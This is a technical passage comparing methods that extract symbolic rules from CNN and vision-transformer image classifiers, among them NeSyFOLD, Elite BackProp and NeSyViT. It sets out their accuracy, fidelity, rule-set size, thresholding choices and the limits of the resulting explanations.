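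The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies gives the label. Padalkar and colleagues took a VGG16 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on each of seven tasks. Six tasks used photographs of places, with 5,000 images per class, and the seventh used 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The right half of the table below shows results for networks they retrained with Elite BackProp, which gives each class a few units of its own. "Conditions" is the total number of conditions in the rule set, which they use to measure its size instead of the number of rules. All figures are averages over five runs.

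| Task | Network accuracy | Rules: accuracy | Rules: fidelity | Rules: conditions | Elite BackProp: accuracy | Elite BackProp: fidelity | Elite BackProp: conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 92% | 93% | 28 | 92% | 93% | 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 94% | 84% | 85% | 49 | 86% | 87% | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 92% | 94% | 26 | 91% | 92% | 7 |
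| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 79% | 83% | 60 | 78% | 82% | 23 |
| Five rooms of a home | 85% | 64% | 67% | 131 | 67% | 70% | 30 |
| Ten indoor scenes | 70% | 42% | 46% | 131 | 44% | 49% | 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75% | 75% | 418 | 85% | 85% | 99 |

On the same seven tasks, ERIC averaged 72% accuracy with 211 conditions, while NeSyFOLD on the ordinary networks averaged 75% with 120. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues took its figures from earlier papers, and part of the difference could come from the networks. NeSyFOLD's smaller rule sets are a clearer improvement than its higher accuracy.

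Neither method comes close to preserving accuracy with more than a few classes. The rules lose 5 points with two rooms and 28 with ten indoor scenes. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the poor result on ten scenes to weak units, since even the full network reached only 70% accuracy. They also learned those rules from the 10% of training images in each class that the network was most confident about. Rules based on the clearest offices and bedrooms may have worked poorly on less typical ones in the test set.

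### Training the network to suit the rules

Elite BackProp comes from Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, who wanted shorter rules. During training, the method keeps a running total of each unit's activity on each class. The *K* units with the highest totals form the elite of that class. Any other unit adds a penalty to the training loss when it responds to an image of the class:

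penalty = λ × (unit's total / total of the *K*-th elite unit) × (unit's activity on the image)

where λ sets the overall strength. Suppose K = 2 and four units have totals of 10, 8, 4 and 1 on photographs of highways. The first two are the elite and go unpenalised. The factor in the middle is 4/8 = 0.5 for the third unit and 1/8 = 0.125 for the fourth, so the penalty is heaviest on a unit that comes close to the elite without belonging to it. Training reduces these responses and leaves each class with a handful of strongly active units.

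A July 2026 review by Sawant and Krejčí in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes the result as a reduction in the size and complexity of the rules, "often by more than 60%", with no loss of accuracy or fidelity. The NeSyFOLD figures support the claim about size. The number of conditions fell by between 50% and 77% across the seven tasks, and by more than 60% in five of them. The mean number of conditions fell from 120 to 36.

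The claim of "no loss" holds only when the rules after Elite BackProp are compared with the rules from the ordinary network. In that comparison, accuracy rose in four tasks, stayed the same in one and fell by a point in two. But the rules after Elite BackProp averaged 77.6%, about 12 points below the ordinary networks' 89.9%. The biggest improvement, on the traffic signs, is also the least certain, because accuracy there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 13 points.

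The original experiments by Kasioumis and colleagues show smaller reductions when counting rules instead of conditions. The number of rules fell from 56 to 36 (36%) for three road scenes and from 63 to 32 (49%) for six kinds of animal. The number of different units in the rules, which matters most to someone who has to label the units by hand, fell by 73% for the road scenes and 52% for the animals.

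Kasioumis and colleagues also compared Elite BackProp with other methods that make units fire less often. One of these pushes every unit towards a low average activity, whatever the class. On the road scenes, it produced the same number of rules as Elite BackProp and almost exactly the same sparsity, but its rules were 79.0% accurate, no better than those from the ordinary network. Elite BackProp's rules were 84.5% accurate. Sparse activity alone therefore did little for accuracy here, and Elite BackProp's gain seems to come from dividing the units among the classes.

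A later method trains the units to be nearly on or off before anyone applies a threshold. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the accuracy loss arises because thresholds are applied after the network has learned to use intermediate values. The method assigns certain units to each class, with a target of 1 on images of that class and 0 on all others. During training, it subtracts the threshold from each unit's activity and passes the difference *d* through a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which always lies between 0 and 1. A unit with a target of 1 that exceeds its threshold by only 0.1 gets a value of 0.52 and a loss of 0.64. If it exceeds the threshold by 2, the value is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training thus moves the units away from the threshold, where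 rounding to 0 or 1 would change their values most.

These researchers report accuracy 9% higher than NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, rule sets 53% smaller, and an average gap of 3% between the rules and the network. But in one version of the procedure, they assign the units to the classes at random before training. The network then has to develop units that fit the planned rules, so we can't use the rules to learn how an ordinary classifier would have decided.

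### Rules for a vision transformer

A vision transformer has no convolutional units to threshold, so Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, add a layer of 128 new ones. Their method, NeSyViT, removes the transformer's final classification layer and feeds its summary of the image into the new layer, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They then train the network with a loss that has separate terms for three properties. One term makes images of the same class produce similar outputs and images of different classes produce different ones. Another keeps most outputs low, and the remaining term, the binary entropy, discourages values in the middle:

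−z ln z − (1 − z) ln(1 − z)

The binary entropy of an output *z*, in nats, is 0.69 when *z* is 0.5 and 0.20 when *z* is 0.95. After training, the program rounds each output to 0 or 1 and learns rules with exceptions, as in NeSyFOLD.

Padalkar and Gupta claim 5.14% better accuracy than a standard transformer. This again means percentage points, from an average of 92.86% to 98.0% over the seven NeSyFOLD tasks. The gains vary a great deal:

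| Task | Standard transformer | NeSyViT | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 99% | 100% | 2 |
| The same and kitchen | 98% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 97% | 99% | 3 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 91% | 98% | 5 |
| Five rooms of a home | 90% | 98% | 5 |
| Ten indoor scenes | 76% | 94% | 10 |
| 43 traffic signs | 99% | 98% | 43 |

The ten indoor scenes alone account for half of the average gain, and the median gain is 2 points.

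Most of the rules' gain in accuracy over the standard transformer probably comes from the new training rather than from the conversion to rules. The standard transformer and the one behind the rules were trained separately, with different losses. The rules also receive only rounded versions of the 128 outputs, so they have less information than an ordinary final layer would get from the same outputs. Training an ordinary classification layer on the 128 outputs and comparing it with the rules would test this explanation. Padalkar and Gupta report neither this comparison nor the rules' fidelity.

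The rule counts suggest that the network does nearly all the classifying before the rules are applied. Most tasks have one rule per class and about one unit per rule. For example, the 43 traffic signs have 43 rules that use 44 different units. Since the training loss uses the class labels to group the images, a unit may have learned to detect a whole class. A rule like "if the bedroom unit is on, then bedroom" is short and accurate but explains very little about how the network recognizes a bedroom.

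One example is a set of rules for classifying images as bathroom, bedroom or kitchen. The first rule gives "bedroom" if the unit labelled "bed" is on. If it is off, the second gives "bathroom" if a unit labelled "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" is also off. The third gives "kitchen" if a unit labelled "refrigerator" is on. The second rule makes sense only after the first has failed, because most bedrooms have no refrigerator either. Padalkar and Gupta looked at the images that most activate the three units and found that only the "bed" unit clearly matches its label, while the other two respond to mixtures of things.

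In the NeSyViT paper, Padalkar and Gupta put the average accuracy loss of its predecessor, NeSyFOLD, at 10.14%, but the accuracies in the NeSyFOLD paper give an average loss of 12.3 points for the same seven tasks with Elite BackProp. They may have compared the rules with a different set of networks.

### Where the accuracy goes

A threshold records only whether a unit's activity was above or below it, so the rules can give a different label from the network. Suppose the network in the forest example subtracts the walls number from the trees number and outputs "forest road" if the result is positive. Like the rules, it labels all six training photographs correctly. Now take a photograph of dense forest with a small cabin, with 20 for trees and 4 for walls. The network outputs "forest road" because the result is 16, but the rules give "street" because 4 is above the walls threshold of 3, so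 the exception applies. The labels also differ for a road with a few young trees and no buildings, with 4 for trees and 0 for walls. The network again outputs "forest road", but the rules don't, because the trees unit counts as off.

The choice of threshold also matters, and it varies between methods. ERIC uses the mean, NeSyFOLD the weighted formula above, and Kasioumis and colleagues the mean plus one standard deviation. For the trees unit, whose values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.7, the thresholds are 5, 5.6 and 8.7. The unit counts as on in images 1 to 4 with either of the first two thresholds, but only in image 1 with the third. Under the third threshold, "trees" would mean "an unusual amount of trees", and the program would need other rules for the remaining forest roads.

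Reducing each map to one number also discards where in the photograph the response occurred. A simple total can also be the same for a faint, widespread response and a strong, local one. For example, nine positions with an activation of 1 and a single position with an activation of 9 both total 9. NeSyFOLD's measure, the square root of the sum of squares, is 3 in the first case and 9 in the second.

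CoReX, a method published in 2024, deals with this by adding spatial relations between concepts to the rules, so a rule for cars could require a window above a wheel. CoReX also masks concepts to check whether the classifier's decision depends on them. This is useful because a program that learns rules from a table may pick any unit that happens to separate the classes in the training images. If masking a concept doesn't change the classifier's decision, a rule that relies on that concept doesn't describe that decision, even if the rule is accurate.

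All these losses get worse with more classes. The presence of a bed can be enough to tell a bedroom from a bathroom. But hotel rooms also have beds, and home offices have much the same furniture as offices, so the ten-scene task depends on how much of something is visible, and where. Padalkar and colleagues' NeSyFOLD paper attributes the trend to the number of units, because with more classes, more units carry relevant information, and thresholding discards some of it from each one. Rule sets also grow, because every class needs at least one rule, except for one class that can be the default.

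Poor labels make the rules misleading to read but don't lower accuracy, since the rules work just as well with numbered units. For ERIC, Townsend and colleagues named the units by hand after looking at the ten images that activated each one most. Some units were easy to name, such as one that responds to crowds. They called another "TreesMisc" because the most specific description they could find for it was something in the centre of a forest picture.

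NeSyFOLD automates the naming with photographs in which people have marked every object. It takes the ten images that activate a unit most, marks the active region in each, and scores every concept by

(pixels in both the region and the concept) / (pixels in the region)

The paper calls this intersection over union, like the score in Network Dissection, but the formula divides by the unit's region alone. If 15 of the region's 20 pixels lie on a cabinet, the score is 0.75, whether the cabinet covers 15 pixels of the photograph or 1,500. The score doesn't fall when a unit misses most of an object, and it tends to be higher for things that fill large parts of a room. A unit can also get several names. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, a margin of 0.1 gives the label "cabinets, doors".

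To check the labels, Padalkar and colleagues looked at photographs that the rules had classified correctly and judged whether at least one of the named concepts was visible in the unit's active region. Wider margins gave better results because a label with four names is easier to satisfy than a label with one. Networks trained with Elite BackProp did better with fewer names per unit, which is more convincing evidence that their units respond to single concepts. If a unit is polysemantic, though, the reader can't tell from even an accurate list of names which of the concepts were present in a particular photograph.

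### Accuracy against the number of rules

Researchers count rules or conditions because long rule sets are hard to understand, as experiments with readers have confirmed. The table lists the size and accuracy of each rule set. The figures for ERIC are averages over ten tasks, and those for NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT are averages over seven.

| Method and task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rules | Conditions |
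|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIC, three road scenes | 87.9% | 78.3% | 33 | 178 |
| Decision tree, three road scenes | 87.5% | 79.0% | 56 | not given |
| The same after Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 84.5% | 36 | not given |
| Decision tree, six animals | 86.5% | 57.2% | 63 | not given |
| The same after Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 71.5% | 32 | not given |
| NeSyFOLD | 89.9% | 75.4% | not given | 120 |
| NeSyFOLD after Elite BackProp | 89.9% | 77.6% | not given | 36 |
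| NeSyViT | 92.9% | 98.0% | 10 | 12 |

The first six rows compare the rules with the network they came from. For NeSyFOLD after Elite BackProp, the network accuracy is instead that of the ordinary network before the extra training, and for NeSyViT it is that of the separate standard transformer.

For a fixed network, more rules mean higher accuracy, as ERIC's deeper trees showed. In the table, the shortest rule sets are also the most accurate because the researchers changed the networks. Elite BackProp narrowed the accuracy gap between the rules and their own network from 8.5 to 5.0 points on the road scenes, and from 29.3 to 17.7 on the animals, with fewer rules in both cases. Its training makes the units do more of the classification and the rules less. NeSyViT takes this so far that the rules do very little of it.

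A short, accurate rule set can therefore arise because a few recognisable parts really do determine the decision, as with the crowd and the missing grass, or because the network has a unit for each class and the rules merely repeat that unit's output. The number of rules is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking what the units respond to.

### The detectors stay neural

All of these methods turn the decision into rules but leave the detectors as they are: learned parts of the network, even when researchers retrain it to suit the rules. A rule that contains "bathtub" still depends on a unit in the thirteenth convolutional layer of a VGG16, and on all the learned weights beneath it, to detect the bathtub. If the unit mistakes a white sofa for a bathtub, the rule will produce a readable but wrong explanation. An accuracy of 92% for such a system therefore shows how well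 rules can replace the final layers, but it is not evidence that anyone could write a bathtub detector.

Padalkar and colleagues suggest that someone could add a new class by writing a rule such as "beach, if sand and water", without any training. This requires a network that already has reliable units for sand and water, because a rule can't supply a detector that the network never learned.

Sawant and Krejčí also warn that in many cases the rules approximate the boundary between the network's classes, and that the network may compute its answer in some other way. High fidelity doesn't rule this out, because two methods can agree on nearly every test photograph while using different units.

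It is possible to turn a whole network into rules with no loss at all. NN2Rules does this for small networks, and its full rule lists give the same answer as the network for every input. But it works on tabular data, in which each input is a short row of facts. Take an invented network that approves a loan if

2 × (high income) + 2 × (owns a home) − 3 × (in debt) − 1

is above zero, where each fact is 1 if true and 0 if false. There are only eight possible applicants, and checking them all shows that the formula is identical to "approve, if not in debt and either high income or owns a home". Nothing neural remains, and accuracy and fidelity are both preserved exactly.

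A 224×224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. Rule extractors for images avoid this problem by starting from a few hundred units that the network has computed from the pixels. They therefore skip the part of the network that contains the curve, colour and texture detectors.

In a second set of experiments, Townsend and colleagues extended the rules to the units in earlier layers. A unit in layer 13, for example, counts as on if certain units in layer 12 are on and others are off. They then added layer 11 and continued down to layer 8. These are explicit rules for detectors, although they ignore position and strength at the layer where they start. Accuracy fell as they added layers, and the number of conditions grew exponentially. Even the longest version started from units in layer 8, so the network still detected every edge, curve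 and patch of colour without explicit rules.
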